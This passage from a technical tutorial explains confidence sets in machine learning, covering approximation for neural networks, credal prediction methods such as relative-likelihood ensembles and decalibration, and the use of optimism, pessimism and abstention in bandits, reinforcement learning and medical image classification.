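The harm done when the set excludes the truth depends on the algorithm. On a ball, LinUCB loses some reward but keeps collecting the data that correct its estimate. SafeOpt may already have damaged the robot. It also intersects each new band with all earlier ones. This doesn't reduce coverage when the bands form a valid confidence sequence, but with a scaled radius it makes mistaken exclusions permanent.

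Scaling the radius is a tuning choice when a single mistake does little harm and the learner keeps exploring, or when a separate rule enforces the hard limits, as in LoSBO. The builder can then pick whichever scaling constant performs best in simulation. The result is an exploration rule rather than a 95% confidence set, so its unanimous predictions are not necessarily reliable.

When an irreversible action depends on the truth being in the set, scaling down the radius removes the only safeguard. The builder also can't tune the constant on the real system, because the first bad value may cause the accident the set was meant to prevent. A smaller set then needs a justification that someone can check, such as measurements that support a lower noise level, a commitment to look at the data only once, or a slope limit derived from physics.

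## Approximating the set for large models

The coin's nine biases fit in a table, and a linear model's confidence set is an ellipsoid with a formula, but we can't describe a neural network's confidence set in either way. Testing whether one network belongs to the set is still easy. We run it once on the training data, add up the log-likelihood and compare the total with the threshold. But we can't list all the networks that pass, because the weights are continuous and a tiny change to one of them usually gives another member of the set.

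Most users need only certain facts about the set, such as the highest and lowest probability that any member gives to "cat" for a given image. Finding these two numbers means searching over millions of weights while keeping the training likelihood above the threshold. A gradient search may find a member that gives 80%, but it cannot show that no other member gives 95%.

The threshold can also be uncertain. If the radius is measured from the best fit, the builder needs the highest likelihood that any network can reach, but training may stop at a poorer fit. This error does not reduce coverage, because underestimating the highest likelihood lowers the threshold and enlarges the set.

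### Inner and outer approximations

An *inner approximation* contains only members of the exact set but may omit some, including the true hypothesis. An *outer approximation* contains every member and possibly other hypotheses, so it keeps the exact set's coverage but is less precise. For the coin, the exact set was {0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. If the coin is fair, the inner approximation {0.6, 0.7} omits the true value, 0.5, while the outer approximation {0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8} includes it.

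An inner approximation is enough to prove that members of the set disagree, since this takes only two members, but proving that they all agree takes an outer approximation. Suppose a search has found members that give "cat" between 60% and 80%. The exact range is at least that wide, but it may be much wider. If an outer approximation gives 55% to 90%, "cat" is more likely than not under every member.

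The variational likelihood sets of Kirschner and colleagues lower the threshold, so they are outer approximations. They make the membership test computationally feasible, but finding the most extreme member still requires a search. Many methods for neural networks take a small sample of members and then enlarge the range of their predictions. The enlarged range can be too small in some places and too large in others, which makes it neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

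### Listing every sparse decision tree

For some simpler models, a computer can find the exact set. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input, and a sparse tree asks only a few. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which gives the predicted label. With ten yes-or-no features and at most three questions on any path, there are about 1.08 billion possible trees, counting trees of different form separately even if they make the same predictions.

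A program can score the trees without testing them one by one, because the number of errors a tree makes is the sum of the errors in its leaves. Each leaf is a group of examples defined by at most three answers, and there are only 1,161 such groups, including the full data set. After the program has counted the labels in each group, it can assemble the trees from their parts. Each side of the first question has 10,406 possible subtrees, and any subtree on the left can go with any on the right. Scoring these 20,812 subtrees gives the errors of all 108 million trees that start with that question. If the program sorts the left and right subtrees by errors, it can quickly find the pairs within the tolerance.

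Branch and bound saves more work by discarding many trees at once. Suppose the best tree found so far makes 1,500 errors on 10,000 examples and the tolerance is 700 errors, so the limit is 2,200. If the finished leaves of a partial tree already contain 2,300 errors, every completion of that tree will exceed the limit, so the program discards them all without evaluating them.

With 10,000 examples, the earlier Hoeffding argument requires the same tolerance of 700 errors, or 7 percentage points, for 95% coverage of the best-in-class tree. With 100,000 examples, it requires 2.2 points. So for this class, the builder can have both a proved radius and a complete Rashomon set.

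The number of trees grows quickly, however. There are about 217 billion trees with twenty features instead of ten, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ with ten features and a fourth question on each path. If the lowest possible number of errors is known, a program that runs out of time can still return the trees it has accepted as an inner approximation of the set. Adding all completions of the partial trees it has not yet discarded gives an outer approximation.

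*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys exact methods for such problems. Many are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time, but practical instances are often solvable. According to the survey, the best solvers for one common type of optimization problem have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. One recent branch-and-bound method handles sparse linear regression with up to 100,000 features, but it finds only a single best model. Listing all the near-best models takes more work, and a network with millions of continuous weights needs a different approach.

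### Training networks to different likelihoods

Training several networks from different random starting points is a common way to measure their disagreement. It approximates a confidence set poorly because training pushes every network towards the highest likelihood, so networks with an acceptable but lower likelihood never appear. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues therefore stop training each network at a different point in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025).

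The *relative likelihood* of a network is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting network. The exact set contains every network whose relative likelihood is at least α, the *plausibility level*. In the terms used so far, α corresponds to a log-likelihood radius of ln(1/α). It is not a failure probability. The method approximates the set as follows.

1. Train one network in the usual way and treat it as the best fit.
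2. Choose α and spread target values evenly between α and 1. For α = 0.2 and 20 networks in total, the targets are 0.20, 0.24 and so on up to 0.96, and the reference network has the value 1.
3. Start each new network with a strong bias towards one class, by adding a large constant to one of its outputs. Before training, one network is certain that every image shows a cat, another that every image shows a ship, and so on.
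4. Train each network until its relative likelihood reaches its target, then stop.
5. For a new input, record the lowest and highest probability that the networks give to each class. The *credal set* contains every probability distribution that stays within these intervals.

The biased start spreads out the networks' predictions. Ordinarily initialized networks begin with almost equal probabilities for all classes and tend to move in the same direction during training, whereas the biased ones begin by favoring different classes and so approach the data from different directions.

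Step 5 adds distributions that no network predicted. Suppose three networks give the classes cat, dog and fox the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The intervals are then 0.5 to 0.7 for cat, 0.1 to 0.4 for dog and 0.1 to 0.3 for fox. The distribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) fits these intervals, although it is not a weighted average of the three predictions. A plausible network that nobody trained may also predict probabilities outside the intervals. Löhr and colleagues leave open how many networks a good approximation needs, although their results changed little beyond about 20.

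The tests used three data sets in which many people had labelled each item. The share of people who chose each label served as the true distribution. ChaosNLI contains pairs of sentences, and about 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, with about 51 human labels for each test image. QualityMRI contains 310 medical scans that radiologists rated for image quality. The table gives the share of test items whose distribution of human labels lay in the credal set, followed by the average width of the intervals.

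| Method | ChaosNLI | CIFAR-10 | QualityMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.2 | 85%, width 0.69 | 75%, width 0.23 | 80%, width 0.74 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.6 | 56%, width 0.51 | 63%, width 0.14 | 68%, width 0.64 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.95 | 26%, width 0.26 | 54%, width 0.08 | 51%, width 0.49 |
| Ordinary ensemble, intervals | 45%, width 0.39 | 45%, width 0.04 | 36%, width 0.39 |

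Lowering α raises coverage but widens the intervals. The ordinary ensemble has no such setting, but its coverage is about as high for intervals of the same width. On ChaosNLI, its single result lies on the curve that relative likelihood traces as α varies, and on CIFAR-10 it lies close to the curve. The new method's main advantage is that it can reach higher coverage, though on the medical scans this requires intervals so wide that they give little information.

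Much of the coverage comes from the intervals. When Löhr and colleagues allowed only weighted averages of an ordinary ensemble's predictions on CIFAR-10, coverage fell from 45% to zero, although the interval widths stayed the same. Twenty predictions span only a small part of the space of distributions over ten classes.

### Decalibration

Training 20 networks takes a lot of compute, and for a large pretrained model it is often impossible. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) uses only one trained network and makes its output probabilities less accurate, up to the limit that α sets. This is the reverse of calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities to make them more accurate.

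Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each class, called a logit. Adding a constant t to the logit for "cat" multiplies the odds of "cat" by e^t on every image. The method raises t from zero until the likelihood on the training data falls to α times its original value, then lowers t from zero to the same limit. The log-likelihood is a concave function of t, so the acceptable shifts form a single interval whose ends are easy to compute. The probability of "cat" always rises with t, so these ends also give its lowest and highest probability for any new image. For ten classes, the builder runs 20 such searches, and only needs to run them once.

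Suppose the acceptable shifts for "cat" run from −1 to 1. If the network gives an image a cat probability of 60%, the odds are 1.5. The shifts can lower the odds to 0.55 or raise them to 4.08, so the probability interval runs from 36% to 80%. If the cat probability is 99.9%, the same shifts give an interval from 99.7% to 99.96%.

The second interval shows a weakness of the method. The method gives wide intervals when the network's prediction was already uncertain, but narrow ones when the network was confident, even if it was wrong. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images, misclassified a skin cancer with high confidence, and the decalibrated intervals were also narrow.

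With the coin, decalibration finds the exact set, because shifting the logit produces every possible bias. For α = 0.147 it gives the interval from 0.523 to 0.711, as does Wilks's threshold. In a network, shifting a logit changes one weight in the last layer without changing the millions of others. Hofman and colleagues prove that intervals based on all plausible networks would give an outer approximation of the credal set. In practice they compute intervals using only these shifts, so the intervals lack that guarantee and can be too narrow. Shifting all the logits together would explore more networks, but would make the lowest probability much harder to find.

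The time savings are large. Hofman and colleagues report these times for ten-network ensembles of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Training | Predictions for the test images |
|---|---|---|
| Decalibration | 36 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| Relative likelihood | 3.5 hours | 11.5 seconds |
| Ordinary ensemble | 5.9 hours | 11.4 seconds |

The 36 minutes is the time it takes to train the one network. In coverage tests on CIFAR-10, decalibration produced narrower intervals than the relative-likelihood ensemble at high coverage and similar ones at medium coverage. On ChaosNLI the two methods were about equal at high coverage, and on the medical scans decalibration did better.

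Ensembles were better at detecting unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues measured how often a random photograph of a house number received a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would give 50%. Decalibration reached 88.5% and the relative-likelihood ensemble 91.7%, both at α = 0.95, while an ordinary ensemble of 20 reached 95.7%. At α = 0.2, decalibration scored only 47%, so the level that gives high coverage can be useless for detecting unfamiliar images.

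Decalibration also works with models that outsiders cannot retrain, because it needs only their logits and some labelled data. Hofman and colleagues applied it to CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions. They did not have CLIP's original training data, so they measured likelihood on the CIFAR-10 training images instead. The plausibility level then describes how well the shifted model fits CIFAR-10 rather than CLIP's original training data.

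### The CIFAR-10-H coverage test

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven methods on CIFAR-10-H, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10. All the methods used ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs. They plotted the share of test images whose human label distribution lay in the credal set against the set's average width. For methods with a plausibility level α, they varied it from 0, which admits every distribution, to 1, which keeps only the best fit.

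The comparison included ordinary ensembles, the relative-likelihood ensemble, decalibration and a new method called CreWare. CreWare kept coverage high with fairly narrow sets, which its developers call competitive. They make a stronger claim about detecting unfamiliar images, where it beat all six other methods. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, it scored 98.0%, against 96.9% for the relative-likelihood ensemble and 91.1% for decalibration.

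CreWare doesn't collect plausible networks at all. It runs the new image through one trained network and compares the network's internal representation of it with those of the 200 most similar training images. Each of these counts as evidence for its own label, with a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance. If e is the total weight and p̂ gives each class's share of it, the method keeps every distribution p with

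KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ ln(1/α)/e.

Suppose the evidence is 8 for cat and 2 for dog, and α = 0.95. The cat probability then lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If the image is less like the training data and the evidence is only 0.8 and 0.2, the interval widens to between 0.65 and 0.91. An ensemble has no rule that widens the interval for unfamiliar images, and its members may agree on an image unlike any in their training data. With this rule, however, the hypotheses are separate guesses about each image, and no model of the whole task connects them, so a guarantee for one true network cannot carry over. The 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues lists formal guarantees as an open question.

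The human labels limit what any such test can establish. An image that 2% of all people would call a dog has a 36% chance of receiving no "dog" label from 51 people. If people are evenly split between two classes, each class's measured share has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A narrow credal set around the correct distribution can therefore exclude the measured one and be counted as a miss.

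### Why a plausibility level is not a coverage probability

In the 2025 experiment, the relative-likelihood ensemble covered 54% of the CIFAR-10 images with α = 0.95 and 75% with α = 0.2. This is consistent with the method, because the plausibility level α is a ratio of likelihoods, not a target coverage rate. Raising α makes the set smaller, which lowers coverage.

Wilks's theorem can translate the ratio into approximate coverage for regular models with large samples, and the answer depends on the number of parameters.

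| Number of parameters | Coverage at α = 0.95 | Coverage at α = 0.2 | α needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 93% | 0.147 |
| 2 | 5% | 80% | 0.05 |
| 10 | almost 0% | 2.4% | 0.0001 |

The 2026 paper by Löhr and colleagues cites this theorem to justify treating the exact set as a confidence region. But for a ResNet18, with about 11 million weights, the formula would give a log-likelihood radius of about 5.5 million. On 50,000 training images, even a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a log-likelihood at most 115,000 below that of a perfect fit, so the set would exclude almost nothing.

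The 2025 ensemble experiment almost certainly applied α to the average likelihood per image, rather than to the likelihood of the whole training set as in the definition. At α = 0.2, the least accurate trained member labelled only 49% of the images correctly, against 93.5% for the reference network. A network that mislabels half of 50,000 training images has a total log loss of at least 17,000, because it gives the correct label of each mislabelled image a probability of at most one half. If α had applied to the whole training set, this member's total log loss could have been at most 1.61 higher than the reference network's.

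On that reading, α = 0.95 permits a total gap of about 2,600, and α = 0.2 permits about 80,000. The permitted gap grows in proportion to the amount of data, as it does for a Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance. Anyone who copies a plausibility level from a paper should first check whether it applies to the total gap or the average gap.

### Coverage of predictions and coverage of a hypothesis

If a confidence set contains the true hypothesis and its approximation is exact or outer, every image's credal set contains that image's true distribution. So if the human labels in CIFAR-10-H gave the true distributions exactly, a method with 95% coverage of the true hypothesis would score 100% on the CIFAR-10-H test for at least 95% of training sets.

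A score of 75% means that the intervals contained the human distribution for three quarters of the images, but the networks that supplied the limits may have differed from image to image. Suppose one network is right about only the first of two images, and another is right about only the second. The credal sets cover both images even though neither network is the true hypothesis.

An average over images can also hide failures on the ambiguous ones, because people agree about most CIFAR-10 images. The networks learned from the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, one per image, but the test target is the distribution of labels that a crowd of other people would give. Even a perfect confidence set for the process behind the training labels could miss that distribution.

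A builder who only needs good average coverage of predictions can choose α by experiment. With human labels for 1,000 images not used in training, the builder can try several values of α and pick one whose intervals contain the human distribution 95% of the time. Measuring coverage on a second batch of images then gives an unbiased estimate of coverage for new images from the same source, labelled by similar people.

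## Using the set to predict, act or abstain

Most users of a confidence set want a number that depends on the true hypothesis, such as the chance of rain or the profit from an investment. They can compute this number under every hypothesis in the set and take the lowest and highest values. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the true value lies between these limits, because it is one of the values compared.

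With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the true hypothesis, and all such ranges are then correct simultaneously. This holds for any number of ranges, even if the user chooses the quantities after seeing the set. For the coin that landed heads 62 times in 100 tosses, the set was {0.5, 0.6, 0.7}. The range is therefore 0.5 to 0.7 for the chance of heads on the next toss, and 0.25 to 0.49 for the chance of two heads in a row.

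It is best to compute the final quantity under each member of the set before comparing. The chance of heads followed by tails is θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25, 0.24 or 0.21 for the three biases, so its range is 0.21 to 0.25. This chance also equals the chance of heads minus the chance of two heads, but subtracting the two earlier ranges would give 0.01 to 0.45, because the coin could then have a different bias in each term.

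### Ranges of variable importance

The same step can show how much a prediction depends on one variable. A common measure of a variable's importance is how much a model's error rate rises when someone shuffles that variable's values. Two equally accurate models can depend on different variables, so a variable's importance in one model may mean little.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, compute the lowest and highest values of a variable's importance over a Rashomon set, allowing for variables that nobody recorded. Suppose income affects loan repayment but is missing from the data. Each income level has a true rule that predicts repayment from the recorded variables. The analyst assumes a limit on every such rule's error rate over the whole population, so all the rules lie in the set of models below that limit. The analyst then raises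 the limit to allow for sampling error, finds the lowest and highest importance in the enlarged set, and widens that range by two margins, one for error in measuring importance and one for differences between income groups.

Donnelly and colleagues tested this on data about reoffending, college dropout, loan repayment and wine quality. They divided each data set into two groups and labelled each group with its own small decision tree, so they knew the true importance of every variable. They then hid which group each record came from and drew 100 samples at each of six sizes from 100 to 500,000. The full range met its target coverage of 80% throughout. A set without the allowances for sampling error and for the algorithm's penalty on large trees left out necessary models at every sample size. However, the tests used the true error limit and the true difference between groups, which a real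 analyst would have to guess.

In the loan data, the strongest predictor is a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best model has an error rate of 29%. Once the assumed limit reaches 32%, the range of the score's importance includes zero, even with no margin for differences between groups. This means the data do not rule out replacing the score with other features, which is a weaker conclusion than Donnelly and colleagues' claim that other features could easily replace it. Finding a replacement would require collecting new features.

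### Four ways to use the limits

A papaya grower has to choose a fertilizer, and the confidence set contains three models, A, B and C. Model A fits the past data best. The table gives the expected profit in thousands of euros.

| Fertilizer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compost | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Nitrate | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Seaweed | 4 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

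A grower who trusts the best fit uses nitrate. The confidence set allows four other approaches.

| Approach | Rule | Result here | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | choose the highest upper limit | seaweed | the grower will choose again and can afford a bad season |
| Pessimism | choose the highest lower limit | compost | the data are fixed, or one bad result is costly |
| Abstention | answer only if all members agree | no answer | an expert can take over |
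| Active learning | collect data where members disagree | a trial plot with seaweed | a trial costs less than a mistake |

The grower abstains because the fertilizer with the highest expected profit is different under each model. A trial with seaweed would tell all three models apart, whereas compost gives the same expected profit under A and B.

### Optimism

Let U(a) be the highest value that any member gives to action a. The optimist chooses the action with the highest U(a). Write f* for the true function, a* for the truly best action and f̃ for the member that gives the chosen action its highest value. Then

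f*(a*) ≤ U(a*) ≤ U(a) = f̃(a).

The first step holds because f* is in the set, and the second because the optimist preferred a to a*. Subtracting f*(a), the true value of the chosen action, gives

loss = f*(a*) − f*(a) ≤ f̃(a) − f*(a) ≤ width at a.

The last step holds because f̃ and f* are both in the set. An optimistic choice can therefore fall far short of the best one only where members of the set disagree widely, which is also where a new observation can exclude many of them.

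If model C is true, the grower who tries seaweed earns 1 instead of the 4 compost would have earned. This loss of 3 is within the width of 9. The outcome also rules out A and B if it is not too noisy, and the grower then switches to compost for good. A pessimistic grower would use compost from the start. If model B is true, the pessimistic grower loses 5 every season and never finds out, because A and B predict the same result for compost.

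Pacchiano (2025), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, considers a learner who sees a new situation, such as a new patient, in each of T rounds. The learner's total loss is at most the sum of the widths at the chosen actions. For a class with a small eluder dimension, this sum grows roughly like √T, so the average loss tends to zero. Pacchiano also gives an algorithm for noise with a constant but unknown variance. The √T term in its loss bound is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so the bound is much smaller when outcomes are nearly noise-free.

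### UCRL2 and its plausible worlds

An action can also change which choices come next. A *Markov decision process* describes this with states and actions. Each action earns a reward, here between 0 and 1, and moves the system to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that applies optimism to a confidence set of such processes.

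1. For each state and action, compute the average reward so far and the share of moves to each next state.
2. Keep every process whose rewards and transition probabilities are close enough to these estimates.
3. Find the process in the set, and the policy for it, that together give nearly the highest long-run average reward.
4. Follow that policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, then start again.

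With S states, A actions, t steps so far and N visits to a given state and action, the allowed distances are

rewards: √( 7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2N) ),

transition probabilities: √( 14 S ln(2At/δ) / N ).

The second formula limits the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities, a sum that cannot exceed 2. For ten states, ten actions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.57 after 1,000 visits to each state-action pair and 0.18 after 100,000.

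Step 3 searches infinitely many processes, but each part of the search is simple. Suppose an action leads to three states worth 10, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the allowed distance is 0.2. To get the most favourable distribution, we move a probability of 0.1, half the allowed distance, from the worst state to the best. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expected value rises from 6.5 to 7.5. A pessimist would instead move 0.1 from the best state to the worst and get 5.5.

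Errors in the transition probabilities matter more if mistakes are hard to undo. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the *diameter* D. For each pair of states, take the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from one to the other. D is the largest of these numbers. In the optimistic process, no state can be worth more than D above another, because the learner could walk to the better state and miss at most D in reward on the way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret after T steps is at most

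34 D S √( A T ln(T/δ) ).

For ten states, ten actions and D = 20, this bound falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 12 billion steps. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, for any algorithm, some process of this size causes an expected regret of at least 0.015 √(DSAT), which is about 73,000 after the same number of steps. Both bounds grow like √T apart from a logarithm, and most of the gap between them comes from loose constants.

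Later work reduced the dependence on the number of states. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) uses confidence sets that account for the observed variance and obtains a bound of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the number of states an action can lead to. When Γ is small, this nearly matches the growth of the lower bound. For tasks that restart after H steps, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) uses another optimistic method to reduce the main term from HS√(AT) to √(HSAT).

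Optimism can also explore far too much, as Foster and Rakhlin show for general function classes. Suppose 1,000 patients each come once, and the standard treatment is worth ½ to everyone. Under the true hypothesis, the new treatment is worth 0 to everyone. Under each of the other 1,000 hypotheses, it is worth 1 to a different patient and 0 to the rest. When a patient arrives, the hypothesis under which the new treatment would help that patient is still in the set, because treating earlier patients could not test it. An optimistic doctor therefore gives everyone the new treatment and loses 500 in total. A doctor who always gave the standard treatment would lose nothing, and at most ½ if one of the other hypotheses were true.

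### Checking a property from both sides

Engineers often want to know the highest probability with which a system can reach a goal, such as a robot reaching its charger. Kueffner and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on this probability. They choose what to sample optimistically, following the actions that currently have the highest values.

Their most efficient method, the value test, keeps a set of possible distributions over next states for each action. It does not put a separate interval around each probability. For given values V(r) of the next states r, the least favourable distribution in the set makes the probability of r proportional to

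(observed moves to r) / (η + V(r)).

A computer only has to find the number η that puts this distribution on the edge of the set. Suppose that out of 100 moves, 50 led to a state worth 1, 30 to a state worth 0.5 and 20 to a state worth 0. With η = 2, the probabilities become 43%, 31% and 26%, and the expected value falls from 0.65 to 0.59. The limits hold for all possible values V at once. This is necessary because the method's estimates of V change as it runs.

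Kueffner and colleagues tested the methods on random distributions, each with 100,000 observations and 40 random sets of values. The value test's limits were valid at every sample size, yet they were sometimes narrower than those from separate intervals for each probability, which were valid at only one. In those cases, covering every sample size widened the limits less than estimating each probability separately did. On complete decision processes, the value test needed on average 1.1 times as many samples as the best method for each problem, excluding one process on which it ran out of time.

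### Pessimism

When the data are fixed, acting on an estimate that is too high does not produce new observations to correct it. Suppose a hospital's records cover 100 rarely used treatments, each with a true success rate of 50% and a standard error of 10 percentage points. They also cover one common treatment with a true rate of 60% and a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the 100 rare-treatment estimates will be about 75% on average, so someone who chooses by estimate will usually pick a treatment that works half the time. Lower limits that hold for all 101 treatments with 95% confidence are about 3.3 standard errors below the estimates. These limits are about 42% for the best-looking rare treatment and 57% for the common one, so a pessimist, who chooses by lower limit, picks the common one.

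In *Certified Decisions*, Andrews and Chen (2025) call such a lower limit a certificate. They work with losses, so the certificate is the highest loss that any member of the set assigns to the recommended action. The actual loss exceeds the certificate with probability at most δ. Choosing the action with the lowest worst-case loss gives the best certificate the set allows.

A converse also holds. If a rule recommends an action and states a bound on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, then the hypotheses under which the loss stays within the bound form a confidence set. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over this set guarantees a bound at least as good, apart from an arbitrarily small error when no action reaches the minimum. Guarantees of this kind therefore require considering only worst-case decisions over confidence sets, though the theorem does not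 identify the best set to use.

The decision can depend on whether a grower judges the worst case by profit or by regret. Compost has the highest worst-case profit. Under *minimax regret*, the grower compares each action with the best action under the same model and chooses the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. That shortfall is 5 for compost and 7 for nitrate, both if model B is true, and only 3 for seaweed, if A or C is true. A grower who wants to limit regret therefore chooses seaweed, even though it has the lowest guaranteed profit.

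### The objection that worst cases ignore plausibility

Pessimism gives a barely plausible model in the set as much influence as the best-fitting one. Suppose the grower considered the three models equally likely before seeing the data, and now gives A a probability of 90%, B 8% and C 2%. Model C stays in a prior-posterior ratio set with δ = 0.05, because 2% is more than a twentieth of one third. Averaged over the models, the expected profits are 6.58 for nitrate, 4.98 for compost and 4.42 for seaweed. A Bayesian chooses nitrate and expects to earn 1.60 more than the pessimist. Slightly stronger evidence against C would remove it from the set, and it would then have no influence, even though its probability would hardly have changed.

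But an average depends on the prior. A grower whose prior favoured B might end up with 50% for A, 40% for B and 10% for C, and would choose seaweed. The pessimist can expect a profit of at least 4 from compost under every model in the set, without choosing a prior.

Andrews and Chen study someone who must decide whether to follow an analyst's recommendation and does not fully trust any model of the data. Losses lie between 0 and 1, and a familiar default action has a loss of 0.3. With δ = 0.05, if this person accepts only recommendations whose certificate is at most 0.3, the expected loss is at most 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.335. A misleading certificate can lead to a loss up to 0.7 above the default's, but this happens at most 5% of the time. For someone who cares about both the average and the worst case, Andrews and Chen prove that the best rule either never accepts or lies between this threshold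 rule and the Bayesian rule. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) includes another compromise, which is to place a subjective distribution on the retained set only.

*Thompson sampling*, a Bayesian method for exploration, draws one model from the posterior in each round and takes the best action under that model, so the chance of choosing an action is the posterior probability that it is best. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) restates a classical result that bounds the regret of Thompson sampling by the sum of the confidence sets' widths plus a term for the chance that the sets miss the truth. This is almost the same bound as for optimism. The algorithm never computes the sets, which appear only in the proof. However, its bound applies to regret averaged over truths drawn from the prior, whereas the bound for optimism holds for each truth.

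Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh also study learners that need varied outputs, such as language models that sample their text. These learners aim to match a distribution that favours high rewards, rather than to find the single best action. Their loss depends on the squares of the widths. If the width in round t is 1/√t, the widths add up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds, but their squares add up to about 10. The theorem multiplies the sum of squares by a constant that can be very large if the target distribution strongly favours the best outputs.

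### When a smaller set is enough

A confidence set gives valid limits for every quantity, but a single decision may need only one limit, which a smaller set can provide. The textbook ellipsoid for the five papaya weights had a radius of 3.33 standard errors at 95% coverage. A buyer who needs a 95% lower limit for one papaya, chosen in advance, can subtract 1.645 standard errors from its predicted score. An ellipsoid of radius 1.645 gives the same limit, even though it contains the true weights only about 25% of the time.

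In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) study Markov decision processes with fixed data, where a pessimistic policy needs a lower bound on its true return. A confidence region for the transition probabilities gives a bound that holds for all policies and all possible state values. Petrik and Russell show that the bound only has to hold for the policy the learner finally uses, with the values computed for that policy. The set therefore need not contain the true transition probabilities, as long as it contains a distribution at least as unfavourable as the true one for those values.

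The values and the set depend on each other, so the RSVF algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the values and builds a small set that is safe for them. It then finds the best pessimistic policy, adds that policy's values to its list and enlarges the set if necessary. It stops when the set is safe for the newest values. This may never happen, in which case the algorithm can use an ordinary credible region instead.

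Petrik and Russell first tested RSVF on a single action that leads to five states with known values, using 200 simulated data sets of each size. The limits on return were allowed to fail 5% of the time. RSVF's limits failed about that often, while those from credible regions and Hoeffding's inequality never failed and were further from the true return. In two complete decision processes, RSVF's limits were again tighter than the others but never failed, so even its smaller sets were larger than necessary.

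The guarantee is Bayesian. The learner chooses the policy after seeing the data, and the proof treats the data as fixed and the true probabilities as random draws from the posterior. With a bad prior, the limits may fail more often than stated. A confidence region protects against a bad prior and lets the user change policies later without collecting new data.

The set needed depends on the decision, so the conventional 95% coverage may be the wrong target. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) recommends that researchers who study decisions based on confidence sets stop fixing the coverage in advance. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves that the coverage level doesn't affect the minimax-regret choice of whether to provide a treatment when the interval for its benefit is symmetric around the estimate. Suppose the estimated benefit is 0.5 with a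 standard error of 1. The 95% interval runs from −1.46 to 2.46, so the maximum regret is 1.46 from providing the treatment and 2.46 from withholding it. Minimax regret therefore favors providing it. The 99% interval runs from −2.08 to 3.08 and leads to the same choice. With any such symmetric interval, the treatment is provided whenever the estimate is positive.

### Abstention and conflicting predictions

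A learner that answers only when all members of the set agree answers less often but more reliably. If the true rule is in the set, every unanimous answer matches it. How often the learner can answer depends on the size of the set. Suppose softness is spread evenly and the true papaya cut-off is in the middle of the range. With 198 clean labels, the remaining cut-offs disagree on about 1% of fruit. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the earlier set keeps cut-offs with a risk of up to about 0.4 on either side, and the learner abstains on about 80% of fruit.

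Researchers can compare only the neural networks in the set that they have trained. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 classifiers on five kinds of medical image. The main experiment used a group of 50 networks for each combination of four architectures and five data sets. Networks in the same group had the same training data and settings and differed only in the random initial weights of their last layer.

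The 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of test images for blood cells with the ConvNeXt architecture, and on 50% for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2. When the networks disagree, a patient's diagnosis depends on which random starting weights the developer used. A larger network reduced disagreement when it also improved accuracy. On breast ultrasound images, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points and the share of unanimous cases by 12.8 points, while on blood cells neither changed much.

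Lockfisch and colleagues describe nearly all the networks in a group as equally valid, because comparing separate confidence intervals for their accuracies ruled out only two of the 1,000. This comparison is weak because it ignores the errors that the networks share. For ConvNeXt on abdominal scans, a paired test on the test images distinguished 88% of the networks from the best one. Some of the measured conflict therefore comes from slightly worse networks, although every group had several that the test could not distinguish from the best.

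The researchers then formed groups of two, five or ten networks that answered only when all their members agreed. With the ResNet50 architecture on retinal scans, two single networks agreed on 94.6% of images, and two groups of ten agreed on 96.2% of the images both answered. For breast ultrasound images, with only 156 test cases, agreement fell from 90.0% to 87.9%. Accuracy on the answered cases generally improved, but all the networks gave the same wrong diagnosis for some chest X-rays.

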